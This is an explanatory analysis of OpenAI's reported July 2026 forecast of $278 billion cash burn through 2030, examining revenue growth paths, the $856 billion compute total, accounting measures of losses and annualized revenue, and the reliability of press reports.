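# OpenAI's projected $278 billion cash burn through 2030

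## The report of September 2026 and the terms it uses

OpenAI is an American company that develops artificial intelligence models, including the ones behind its chatbot, ChatGPT. It sells ChatGPT subscriptions and charges businesses and software developers to use its models in their own products. It spends more cash than it takes in, and investors make up the difference.

On 18 September 2026 the Financial Times reported how large OpenAI expected that difference to be over five years. The newspaper had seen a company presentation, which OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal, as Stan noted in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). Its intended readers were therefore presumably the suppliers or financiers on the other side of that deal, rather than OpenAI's shareholders. The main figures appear in Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion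 by 2030*:

- negative free cash flow of $278 billion in total for 2026 to 2030 (roughly, that much more cash going out than coming in)
- about $856 billion of spending on computing power and infrastructure by the end of 2030, which makes this OpenAI's largest expense
- revenue of $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030
- revenue of $840 billion over the five years together

OpenAI was in talks with investors about a new funding round at the time, so the numbers drew a lot of attention.

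### How far to trust the figures

Everything the public knows about the presentation comes from one newspaper's reading of one private document. Reuters repeated the headline number the same day and added that it "could not immediately verify the report" (Dey, 2026, *OpenAI expects to burn through almost $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*). The Milwaukee Sun published fuller figures four days later, still without comment from OpenAI. Bloomberg also covered the story and corrected its version shortly after publication. Stan mentions the correction but doesn't say what it changed, so any number taken from Bloomberg's first version is worth checking against another account.

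The later accounts agree on the main figures, but they all draw on the same Financial Times article, so their agreement mostly shows that the journalists copied the numbers correctly. Their paraphrases differ. The Milwaukee Sun attributes to the Financial Times the statement that OpenAI is on track to use up by 2028 the $122 billion it raised from investors in March 2026. A Chinese account, 中财网's *OpenAI算了笔惊人的账* (2026), attributes the same estimate to the presentation itself. The first could be a journalist's inference, while the second would be OpenAI's own expectation, which would be much stronger evidence.

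Still, the figures are probably OpenAI's. The Information, a technology news site, had already reported on internal financial documents with forecasts of a similar size. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and operating its models. It would therefore be surprising if the Financial Times had grossly misread the figures.

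It is less clear what the $856 billion covers. In July, the month OpenAI prepared the presentation, Hess (2026) reported in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* a smaller figure for what seems to be the same spending, $750 billion on compute by 2030. The presentation's figure is about 14% higher. Stan also compares it with the target of around $600 billion that OpenAI gave investors in February, but warns that the February figure was for "compute" and the July one for "computing power and infrastructure". The broader label may explain part of that gap. It may also explain the difference between the two July figures, or one of them may be older.

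Then there is the purpose of the document. A budget is an internal limit: a company's leadership approves it, and managers may spend up to the amounts in it. Audited accounts record a period that has already ended, and an outside auditor has tested them against contracts, bank records and accounting rules. A forecast for a computing deal has neither kind of authority. It rests on assumptions about future customers, prices and chips, and OpenAI can change its plans the next month without breaking any promise the forecast contains. (The contract that follows from the deal is another matter.)

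A computing partner has good reason to ask for such a forecast. Companies that build data centers for OpenAI often borrow the money and rely on OpenAI's payments to repay it. The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025) put the borrowing on course to reach almost $100 billion by late 2025. These builders and their lenders will want to know whether OpenAI can still pay its bills in 2030, which probably explains the five-year horizon. Their concern also gives OpenAI a motive to show fast-growing revenue and a manageable deficit. But OpenAI has reasons not to exaggerate, since misleading a business partner carries legal risk and overstating its growth could leave it with more capacity than it can afford. Motive alone doesn't show that the forecast is distorted, but I would still expect it to be optimistic.

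An independent check may not come soon. OpenAI filed confidentially in June for an initial public offering (a first sale of shares on the stock market), and the public version of the filing would include audited accounts. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would not go public in 2026, the Milwaukee Sun reported.

Forecasts like this one also go out of date quickly. When an earlier set of OpenAI's projections became public, Fortune (2025) pointed out that they predated the company's latest computing deals, so spending was likely to be higher than projected. The July forecast has also gone out of date, at least for its first year. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* describes spending that accelerated sharply in the second half of 2026.

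### Computing and revenue terms

*Compute* means the chips, servers and data-center capacity, owned or rented, that a company uses to train and run AI models. *Training* is building a model by processing enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. *Inference* is running the model to answer a user.

A company pays for training before the model earns anything, and the bill is the same however many people use it. Inference costs rise with use, so if OpenAI's revenue grows almost tenfold, its inference bill will grow a lot too, unless each answer becomes much cheaper to produce or customers pay much more for it. A company has more control over how much it spends on training, although cutting that spending risks letting competitors get ahead.

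*Annualized revenue* is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year, for example one month's sales times twelve. It is useful for a fast-growing company but easy to misread. According to 中财网, new models raised OpenAI's annualized revenue by about 20% in July. If a company's monthly sales rise 20%, from $100 million to $120 million, its annualized revenue rises from $1.2 billion to $1.44 billion, even though it sold only $20 million more than the month before. The $36 billion in the July presentation is a forecast for the whole of 2026, so it is not directly comparable to an annualized figure.

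### Cash burn and losses

*Free cash flow* is the cash a company receives from its operations in a period, minus the cash it spends on operations and on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings. *Cash burn* is negative free cash flow stated as a positive amount, so free cash flow of minus $278 billion and cash burn of $278 billion are the same forecast. Free cash flow excludes money from selling shares or borrowing, so the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March helps fund the projected burn but does not reduce it.

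Losses are calculated differently from cash burn, because accountants try to record revenue and costs in the period they belong to, regardless of when the cash moves. An *operating loss* is the amount by which operating costs exceed revenue. Those costs include stock-based pay (shares that employees receive as part of their wages) and depreciation, which spreads the price of a long-lived asset over the years it is used. OpenAI's *adjusted operating loss* leaves out stock-based pay. A *net loss* is the loss after all items, including interest, taxes and accounting charges that use no cash.

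Tern, a small invented company, shows how far these can differ. It sells a translation program by subscription. In its first year it earns $10 million from subscriptions and collects another $2 million from customers who pay early for the following year. It spends $11 million on wages and rented servers, and pays $3 million in advance for server rental it will use next year. It gives employees shares worth $4 million. It also buys servers for $6 million and expects them to last three years, so depreciation is $2 million a year.

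| Tern's first year, $ million | Effect on operating result | Effect on free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions for this year | +10 | +10 |
| Early payments for next year's subscriptions | 0 | +2 |
| Wages and server rental for this year | −11 | −11 |
| Advance payment for next year's server rental | 0 | −3 |
| Shares for employees | −4 | 0 |
| Servers that last three years | −2 | −6 |
| **Total** | **−7** | **−8** |

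Tern has burned $8 million and made an operating loss of $7 million. Its adjusted operating loss is only $3 million, because that measure excludes the employees' shares. Suppose an investor also holds a right to convert a loan into Tern's shares, and that right has become $5 million more valuable. Depending on the terms, accounting rules can require Tern to record the increase as a charge. Its net loss would then be $12 million, although no more cash has left the company. A journalist could truthfully report any of these four numbers.

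The gap between operating loss and cash burn can widen in the second year. Tern earns $12 million, of which it collected $2 million the year before. Its wages and server rental come to $13 million, of which it has already paid $3 million. It again hands out $4 million in shares, and it buys no new servers. The operating loss is still $7 million, but the cash burn is zero because Tern collects $10 million and pays out $10 million during the year.

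If Tern had instead rented the $6 million worth of servers for $2.5 million a year, its first-year cash burn would have dropped from $8 million to $4.5 million, while its operating loss would have risen to $7.5 million. The servers' owner would have paid the $6 million. Stan argues that OpenAI's computing spending can likewise rise while its forecast cash burn falls, because partners finance much of the construction.

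Years with positive free cash flow offset years with negative free cash flow, so a five-year total for cash burn can be smaller than the shortfall partway through. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* gives OpenAI's forecasts from 2025, when the company expected to burn $17 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2027, $47 billion in 2028 and $8 billion in 2029, then generate $38 billion in 2030. The net burn over the five years would have been $69 billion, but OpenAI would have needed $107 billion from its savings, investors or lenders by the end of 2029. The $278 billion in the July presentation is also a net total. If OpenAI again expects positive free cash flow in the final year, it will need more than $278 billion before then.

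## How the five-year totals fit together

OpenAI expects to spend $16 billion more on computing between 2026 and 2030 than it earns in revenue. The forecast cash burn is $278 billion, which leaves about $262 billion for everything other than computing.

| 2026 to 2030 | $ billion | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 840 | July presentation |
| Computing power and infrastructure | −856 | July presentation |
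| Revenue minus computing | −16 | Calculation |
| Everything else, net | −262 | Calculation |
| Free cash flow | −278 | July presentation |

### The remaining $262 billion

None of the press reports breaks this remainder down, but OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 give some idea of what it could contain. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) lists the main costs: $19.2 billion for research and development, $7.5 billion for cost of revenue (the direct cost of serving customers), $5.7 billion for sales and marketing, and $1.6 billion for administration. About half of the total, $17.2 billion, went to Microsoft, which rents computing capacity to OpenAI. Much of the other half presumably paid for staff, advertising and offices, but some may have gone to other computing suppliers, so the accounts don't separate computing from other costs.

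Several other kinds of payment could also be in the $262 billion:

- OpenAI owes Microsoft a share of its revenue. These payments have a cap and run only through 2030, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, so whatever OpenAI still owes falls within the forecast period.
- OpenAI is developing a consumer device and a custom AI chip called Jalapeno, as 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, mentions. The device belongs in the remainder. The chip might count as computing.
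- If OpenAI borrows, it will pay interest. It plans to raise debt and has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.
- Some of the remainder may be timing, for example if OpenAI pays suppliers before the end of 2030 for services it will use in 2031.

The $262 billion is a net figure. Interest on OpenAI's savings and early payments from customers would reduce it, so actual spending could be higher. It excludes shares that OpenAI gives to employees.

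The remainder averages $52 billion a year, compared with total costs of $34 billion in 2025, including computing. But it looks rather tight relative to revenue. It equals 31% of forecast revenue, while sales, marketing and administration alone came to 56% of revenue in 2025. At that rate they would cost about $470 billion over the five years. The 2025 costs include stock-based pay, so the share that OpenAI paid in cash was probably lower. The forecast therefore seems to depend on overheads growing much more slowly than sales. That is plausible for administration, since accounting staff, for example, needn't grow as fast as revenue. I am less confident about marketing, because OpenAI is competing hard for business customers.

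These calculations assume that OpenAI pays the full $856 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030. It may pay less in that period, because partners finance much of the construction and OpenAI may repay them over a longer period. If it paid $100 billion of that sum after 2030, the remainder would rise from $262 billion to $362 billion. The remainder would also be larger if the $856 billion includes spending from before 2026. Stan describes the figure as spending across the same period as the burn, but the Milwaukee Sun says only that OpenAI will spend it by the end of 2030.

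The projected burn is a fairly small difference between two very large totals. Revenue of $840 billion plus a burn of $278 billion implies that OpenAI will spend about $1.1 trillion, roughly three quarters of it on computing. If revenue came in 10% below forecast and costs stayed the same, the burn would rise by $84 billion, or 30%. Costs would probably fall too, because fewer customers would mean less inference, but a modest error in either total could still change the burn substantially. The $278 billion is therefore less certain than the revenue and spending forecasts it depends on.

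### Does computing "outpace" revenue?

The headline of *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (Shilov, 2026) says that the "$856 billion compute tab outpaces tenfold revenue surge". A Chinese account, *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026), similarly says that OpenAI's spending far exceeds its revenue growth.

These statements compare a sum of money with a rate of growth. If someone pays $60,000 in rent over five years while their salary doubles, that doesn't mean the rent outpaced the salary, because the rent might not have risen at all. Compared like for like, computing will cost about 2% more than total revenue over the five years.

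Computing spending might still grow faster than revenue, but we can't tell from the totals without a figure for 2026. If OpenAI spends $50 billion on computing in 2026 and raises that by the same percentage every year, it would need increases of about 65% a year to reach the $856 billion total. Spending would then be $366 billion in 2030, a sevenfold rise, compared with a nearly tenfold rise in revenue. If OpenAI instead spent only $20 billion in 2026, its computing bill would have to grow almost 24-fold. With steady growth, computing and revenue would grow at the same rate if the 2026 bill were about $41 billion. Above that, contrary to what the headline suggests, computing would grow more slowly than revenue, and OpenAI would get closer to covering the bill from its sales.

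### The revenue path

Growth from $36 billion to $350 billion in four years is about 77% a year. If revenue grew at exactly that rate every year, the five years would add up to $760 billion, $80 billion less than the reported total. The first and last years are fixed, so the extra $80 billion has to come from 2027 to 2029. OpenAI must therefore expect revenue to grow faster than 77% early on and more slowly later.

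The table shows the steady path and two alternatives. All three are calculations, and many other paths would also fit the reported total.

| Revenue, $ billion | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% growth every year | 36 | 64 | 112 | 198 | 350 | 760 |
| 150% growth in 2027, then about 57% a year | 36 | 90 | 141 | 223 | 350 | 840 |
| $105 billion in 2027, then about 49% a year | 36 | 105 | 157 | 234 | 350 | 882 |

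The $105 billion in the last row is OpenAI's more recent forecast for 2027, which Dina reported in December. It is far above the steady path's $64 billion, which supports fast early growth, but it is almost too high to fit the July total of $840 billion. Steady growth after 2027 would bring the five-year total to $882 billion, and if growth slowed a little each year, as it usually does when a company gets bigger, the total would be higher still. Revenue could add up to $840 billion only if growth dropped sharply in 2028 and then sped up again.

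That would be a strange forecast. More likely, OpenAI has raised its expectations for 2027 since July or now expects less than $350 billion in 2030. In either case, the December figure comes from a different forecast, so combining it with the July totals is risky.

### The burn after 2027

In December The Information reported that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. If the July total of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030 still holds, that leaves $193 billion for 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year.

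The $278 billion total may no longer be accurate. In February, OpenAI forecast a cash burn of only $25 billion for 2026, according to 杨. If the July total still included that figure and nothing else in the plan has changed, the $20 billion increase in the 2026 forecast would bring the five-year burn to $298 billion. If OpenAI is instead paying some bills earlier than planned, the total could stay the same. The press accounts don't include the July presentation's figures for individual years, so there is no way to tell which is the case.

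At an average of $64 billion a year, OpenAI would burn more cash annually after 2027 than before, even though its revenue is projected to be several times higher by then. The burn would still shrink relative to revenue, from about 129% in 2026 to 38% in 2027 and about 28% for 2028 through 2030 combined.

The 2027 forecast looks optimistic compared with the last three quarters of 2026. 杨 puts the burn in the first quarter of 2026 at $3.7 billion. To reach $45 billion for the year, OpenAI would have to burn an average of almost $14 billion a quarter for the rest of 2026. Four more quarters at that rate would total $55 billion, so to burn only $40 billion in 2027, OpenAI would have to burn cash more slowly while tripling its revenue.

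### Why the yearly path matters more than the sum

OpenAI's 2025 forecast ended with a surplus, which reduced its five-year total for cash burn. That total understated how much cash the company would need along the way, because it couldn't use a surplus expected in 2030 to pay bills due in 2028.

The July total could hide something similar on a larger scale. In February 2026, OpenAI expected positive free cash flow of $39 billion in 2030, according to The Decoder. The second row of the next table assumes this is still the plan, while the other two assume OpenAI is still burning cash in 2030. All three rows start with the December forecasts for 2026 and 2027 and add up to −$278 billion. The figures from 2028 onward are illustrative.

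| Free cash flow, $ billion | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Cash needed at the deepest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even burn after 2027 | −45 | −40 | −64 | −64 | −65 | 278 |
| Surplus in 2030 | −45 | −40 | −116 | −116 | +39 | 317 |
| Burn rising until 2030 | −45 | −40 | −30 | −60 | −103 | 278 |

Investors would value OpenAI very differently depending on how the $278 billion burn was spread over the five years. If OpenAI ran a surplus in 2030, it would need $317 billion by the end of 2029 and would have to find most of it in just two years, but it could then fund itself. If the burn kept rising, OpenAI would need much less money in 2028 but would enter 2031 burning more than $100 billion a year, with no sign of when that would end.

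Comparing the five-year total with national budgets, which normally cover one year, also makes OpenAI's burn look far too large. Shilov makes this comparison in his headline, where he writes that the burn exceeds the budgets of Indonesia and Norway. The burn averages about $56 billion a year, while a government with an annual budget of $200 billion would spend $1 trillion over the same five years. The article's subheading avoids this problem by comparing the burn with what the Slovak government will spend in the same period.

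Both comparisons have another flaw that works in the opposite direction. A budget counts everything a government spends, while cash burn is only the part of OpenAI's spending that its revenue doesn't cover. The closest government equivalent of cash burn is a budget deficit. A comparison with a national budget would have to use OpenAI's total spending, which averages about $224 billion a year in the July figures.

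## The forecast that revenue will rise from $36 billion to $350 billion

OpenAI expects revenue to cover about three quarters of the $1.1 trillion it plans to spend between 2026 and 2030. That would take very fast growth. The $350 billion forecast for 2030 is almost 27 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

### What OpenAI sells

In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI named four sources of revenue: consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, access to its models for developers, and advertising. A year earlier, it had also hoped to earn commissions on shopping. Journalists have reported a full breakdown by product only for a 2025 forecast, so current revenue from some of these sources has to be estimated.

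**Subscriptions.** Consumers pay a monthly fee for a version of ChatGPT with fewer limits than the free one. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by June 2026, but only about 50 million of them paid, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). In the 2025 forecast, which The Decoder published, ChatGPT brings in about $20 billion in 2026 and $90 billion in 2030. A customer who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so OpenAI would need 375 million of them to reach $90 billion. It hopes to have 2.75 billion weekly users by then, according to *OpenAI’s ambitious (and unrealistic?) advertising targets*. About 14% of them would have to pay, compared with 5% or 6% now. The required share would be lower if OpenAI charged more, or if the $90 billion includes ChatGPT subscriptions that companies buy for their staff.

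**Business products.** Companies pay for their employees to use ChatGPT and, increasingly, *agents*, which are programs that carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little supervision. An agent can work for hours on a single request, so a company that pays by usage can spend far more on agents than on a chatbot. In 2025, OpenAI expected agents to bring in only $3 billion in 2026 and $25 billion in 2030. It also sells cybersecurity products under the name Daybreak.

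OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that business sales had come to make up most of the company's revenue (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Business sales more than doubled in the third quarter, while OpenAI's total annualized revenue grew by about 70% (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). If annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of September and half of it came from business customers, these growth rates roughly imply that business revenue rose from about $12.5 billion to $25 billion in three months, and all other revenue from about $17 billion to $25 billion.

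**Access for developers.** Other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. They pay according to how much text the model reads and writes. In 2025, OpenAI forecast API revenue of $5 billion in 2026 and $25 billion in 2030. Current API sales are hard to separate from other business revenue because most API customers are businesses. These customers can leave more easily than a company that has trained thousands of employees to use ChatGPT, since switching models may take only small changes to their software.

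**Advertising.** OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Its software picks ads that suit the conversation. In most campaigns, advertisers pay per click or bid for a particular result. Only people on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, see ads, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026).

Advertising revenue has grown quickly from nothing. It reached an annualized $100 million within six weeks (Babu, 2026, *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*) and $1 billion by the end of August. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put it at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday online sales on 30 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*). The $3 billion figure may partly reflect a seasonal peak.

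OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It will probably miss the 2026 forecast by a wide margin. If annualized ad revenue climbed evenly between the reported figures and then stayed at $3 billion throughout December, ads would earn about $0.9 billion in 2026, roughly a third of the forecast.

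**Shopping commissions.** If someone buys a pair of shoes through ChatGPT, the shop could pay OpenAI a small percentage of the price. In 2025 OpenAI expected to earn about $110 billion from free ChatGPT users between 2026 and 2030, through commissions and possibly ads. None of the 2026 accounts gives any revenue from commissions, and OpenAI left them out when it described its business in August. Advertising seems to have mostly replaced them in the plan.

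| Source of revenue | Latest sign of its size | Forecast for 2030, $ billion | Year of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT subscriptions | About 50 million paying users | 90 | 2025 |
| Agents | Part of business sales, which exceed half of revenue | 25 | 2025 |
| API | Mostly part of business sales | 25 | 2025 |
| Advertising | $3 billion annualized after Cyber Monday | 100 | 2026 |
| Shopping commissions | No reported revenue | Part of 60 for free users and new products | 2025 |

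The forecasts in the table come from different years and overlap, so adding them up would not give a meaningful total.

### How the 2030 target grew

OpenAI has raised its forecast for 2030 at least three times since early 2025.

| When OpenAI made the forecast | Revenue in 2026, $ billion | Revenue in 2027, $ billion | Revenue in 2030, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | – | – | about 174 (calculation) |
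| Third quarter of 2025 | 30 | 60 | 200 |
| February 2026 | – | – | 280 |
| July 2026 | 36 | – | 350 |
| December 2026 (as reported) | 35 | 105 | – |

The February figure comes from Fortune (2026), and the first row is calculated from The Decoder's statement that $200 billion was about 15% above the previous estimate. Between the third quarter of 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI raised its 2030 forecast by 75% but its 2026 forecast by only 20%, so most of the added revenue is in years that can't be checked yet.

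Advertising accounts for at least half of the $80 billion increase in the forecast, from $200 billion to $280 billion. In 2025, OpenAI forecast that free users and new products together would bring in $60 billion in 2030. By April 2026, it expected $102 billion from ads alone, or 36% of all 2030 revenue, according to Drecksler (2026), in *OpenAI projects its advertising business will hit $102B in revenue by 2030*.

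OpenAI expects most of this growth in ad revenue to come from earning more per user. Drecksler puts average ad revenue at $3.50 per user in 2026 and nearly $60 in 2030, a 17-fold rise. Dividing total ad revenue by those averages implies that the audience for ads would grow only about two and a half times, from 0.7 billion to 1.7 billion. The 2025 forecast projected just $15 of revenue per free user in 2030.

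Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, already earns about $60 per user, so the target has a precedent. OpenAI can also reasonably argue that its ads should be valuable because people often ask ChatGPT for help just before they buy something, for example when they are choosing software or planning a renovation. But $60 still looks very ambitious for an ad business that is less than a year old. Subscribers to the more expensive plans, who probably have more money to spend, don't see ads, and if much of ChatGPT's growth comes from poorer countries, advertisers will pay less to reach the new users.

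The next increase, from $280 billion to $350 billion, is harder to explain because no outlet has reported the July forecast by product. OpenAI's new models were lifting sales that month, so higher expectations for business products probably explain some of the increase. If advertising still brings in $100 billion in 2030, the other sources would have to bring in $250 billion. In 2025, OpenAI expected $140 billion from ChatGPT, agents and the API combined.

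OpenAI's near-term revenue forecasts have held up well. It expected about $13 billion in 2025 and earned $13.07 billion. It expected $30 billion in 2026 and will probably earn about $35 billion. Sceptics have also sometimes dismissed its longer-term forecasts too quickly. When OpenAI projected $129 billion for 2029, Battelle (2025), in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*, called it "fantasy" because revenue would have to more than double every year for five years. After the growth since then, OpenAI could reach $129 billion in 2029 by growing about 54% a year, which would still be fast for a company of its size but not fantasy.

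OpenAI has made its revenue targets much more ambitious. In 2024, it expected annual revenue to reach $100 billion in 2029, according to Fortune (2025). When an interviewer suggested in late 2025 that it might reach that figure in 2028 or 2029, Altman replied, "How about '27?" The latest forecast for 2027 is $105 billion.

### Revenue in 2026

OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 18% more than in the first, and $10 billion in the third, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). This puts first-quarter revenue at about $5.7 billion, so OpenAI needs about $12.6 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the $35 billion it now expects for the year.

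| 2026 | Revenue, $ billion | Growth from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 5.7 | – |
| Second quarter | 6.7 | 18% |
| Third quarter | 10.0 | 49% |
| Fourth quarter, needed for $35 billion | 12.6 | 26% |
| **Full year** | **35.0** | |

Revenue of $12.6 billion a quarter is about $50 billion a year, and OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached that level by the end of September. The company could come very close to its full-year forecast without growing after September. Reaching the $36 billion in the July presentation would take $13.6 billion in the fourth quarter.

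This also means that the next quarterly result could look much better than recent sales justify. Sales grew during the third quarter, so its total includes much lower sales from July. If monthly sales then stayed at the September level through December, OpenAI could still report quarterly growth of about 25%. The quarterly figures would not show that sales had stopped growing until early 2027.

### The $70 billion that became $50 billion

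On 29 September, Mills reported for Axios that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the Financial Times put it at about $50 billion. The difference came mainly from an attempt to count OpenAI's sales the way its competitor Anthropic does (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*).

Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power, instead of directly from the developer. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $16, which is about the share Anthropic pays its cloud partners, according to a Reuters analysis in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the $16 as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales.

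| A $100 sale through a cloud provider | Counted in full | Counted as the developer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 84 |
| Provider's cut, as an expense | −16 | 0 |
| Left for the developer | 84 | 84 |

US accounting rules allow both methods, depending on factors such as who controls the customer relationship. The developer ends up with $84 either way, so the choice doesn't affect cash burn, but it does affect comparisons between companies. If OpenAI switched to counting such sales in full, its reported revenue would move closer to the $350 billion forecast for 2030, even though it would receive no more money.

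A 16% cut can't explain the whole gap, though. It would amount to $20 billion of annualized revenue only if OpenAI had $125 billion of annualized sales through partners, far more than its entire business. Either its partners keep a much larger share, or the $70 billion included sales that OpenAI normally leaves out. Reuters reported that OpenAI excludes sales through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, which supports the second possibility.

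A simpler mistake may also have contributed to the $70 billion figure. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026), summarizing an account in The Information, says the figure began as one investor's estimate, made after Friar said that annualized revenue had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. Outlets had also reported that annualized revenue passed $40 billion in mid-August. The investor may have added 70% to $40 billion, which gives $68 billion but counts the growth of July and early August twice, though this is a guess. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the higher figure to investors, but a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI.

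The third-quarter results fit the $50 billion figure much better than the $70 billion one. If annualized revenue grew 70% to reach $50 billion, it started the quarter at about $29 billion and averaged roughly $40 billion. That works out to $10 billion for the quarter, which is what OpenAI reported. The same calculation with $70 billion gives almost $14 billion.

### A flat October and November

In October, OpenAI told investors that it expected annualized revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year. This time it apparently used its own method of counting. It expected most of the increase to come from business sales.

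The Wall Street Journal reported in December that OpenAI's annualized revenue was still roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below the company's internal expectations. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) covers the report and OpenAI's response. The shortfall implies that OpenAI had expected about $62.5 billion by then, roughly in line with steady growth from $50 billion to $70 billion. To reach $70 billion, annualized revenue would need to grow 40% in December.

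OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and becoming more diversified. It pointed out that annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was "scaling rapidly". Neither point contradicts the Journal, because the third quarter ended in September, before the flat period began, and advertising is still too small to move the total much. Ads added perhaps $1 billion of annualized revenue in the two flat months, so other revenue may have slipped a little, although a rounded figure like $50 billion could hide a change of that size.

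It is also unclear how OpenAI calculated the $50 billion, and the company declined to explain its method to Forlini. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company adds its income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. That projection can change quickly because customers who pay by usage can cut back at any time.

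The Journal's sources blamed the standstill largely on GPT-6.2, a model that some early testers disliked. Insiders also said that customers hadn't increased their spending. These explanations have different implications for 2027. If a weak model is the main problem, a better one could restart growth within months. Revenue followed a similar pattern earlier, growing slowly in the second quarter and then jumping as demand for newer models picked up, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But if many business customers have already bought about as much as they want at current prices, a better model may not be enough to restart growth.

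Two months is too short a period to draw a conclusion from, but the same caution applies to the third quarter, which provides most of the evidence that business sales can keep doubling.

### What $105 billion in 2027 would take

The 2027 forecast is the first serious test of the path to $350 billion. OpenAI has told investors it expects revenue to triple that year to about $105 billion, Dina reported in December. Revenue grew by a factor of about 2.7 in 2026, but it started from a much lower level, and the best quarter came in the middle of the year.

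Annual revenue includes sales from the whole year, so OpenAI can't rely on growth late in 2027 alone to reach $105 billion. If it starts the year at an annualized $50 billion and grows by the same percentage every month, it has to end the year at an annualized rate of about $190 billion to reach that total. Starting at $70 billion would have required much less growth.

| Annualized revenue at the start of 2027 | Needed by the end of 2027 | Growth per month |
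|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | about $190 billion | 12% |
| $70 billion | about $150 billion | 6.5% |

Annualized revenue would therefore have to grow 3.8-fold in 2027. It grew a little over threefold in 2025, from about $6 billion to $20 billion, and 2.5-fold in the first eleven months of 2026. If it grew 2.5-fold again in 2027, OpenAI's revenue for the year would be about $82 billion, which is $23 billion less than forecast.

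If revenue didn't grow, OpenAI would take in $50 billion in 2027, $55 billion less than it expects. With unchanged costs, it would burn $95 billion that year instead of the projected $40 billion. OpenAI would surely spend less in that case, but it may not be able to cut its computing bill fast enough to offset the shortfall.

The strongest evidence for the forecast is the third quarter of 2026, when annualized revenue grew by about 19% a month. To meet the forecast, OpenAI would need only about two thirds of that pace, but for a full year. At their present rate, ads would earn $3 billion in 2027, compared with the $11 billion OpenAI expected. Even if they earned $11 billion, the other $94 billion of that year's forecast revenue would have to come from subscriptions, business products and the API.

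Most of the growth therefore has to come from business customers, and competition for them is strong. Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion by its own count, is well established with these customers. Google's Neon model has been gaining users since November, according to data that Forlini cites from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in December. Developers who can choose among several good models have little reason to pay much more for OpenAI's.

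OpenAI has responded by sharply cutting its prices to win business customers from Anthropic and to compete with cheap *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, according to a September report. The cuts seem to have worked, at least for a while. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times, lists "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery in the third quarter. In December, OpenAI offered government agencies in California a 50% discount on usage, EconoTimes reported.

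Lower prices make the revenue forecast harder to reach in one respect, because customers have to use more to spend the same amount. If OpenAI halved its prices, usage would have to rise sixfold for revenue to triple. AI agents could make that possible, since they use far more computing power than chat does. But OpenAI would also have to pay for that computing power. In 2025, it spent about 57 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue. At half the price and the same cost per answer, it would spend about $1.15, so every additional sale would increase the cash burn.

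## What the $856 billion for computing pays for

OpenAI uses computing power to develop new models and to run them for paying customers and the far larger number of people who use them for free. No outlet has reported how the $856 billion divides among these uses. OpenAI's earlier forecasts and accounts suggest that about two thirds goes to developing models and one third to running them.

### What drives each cost

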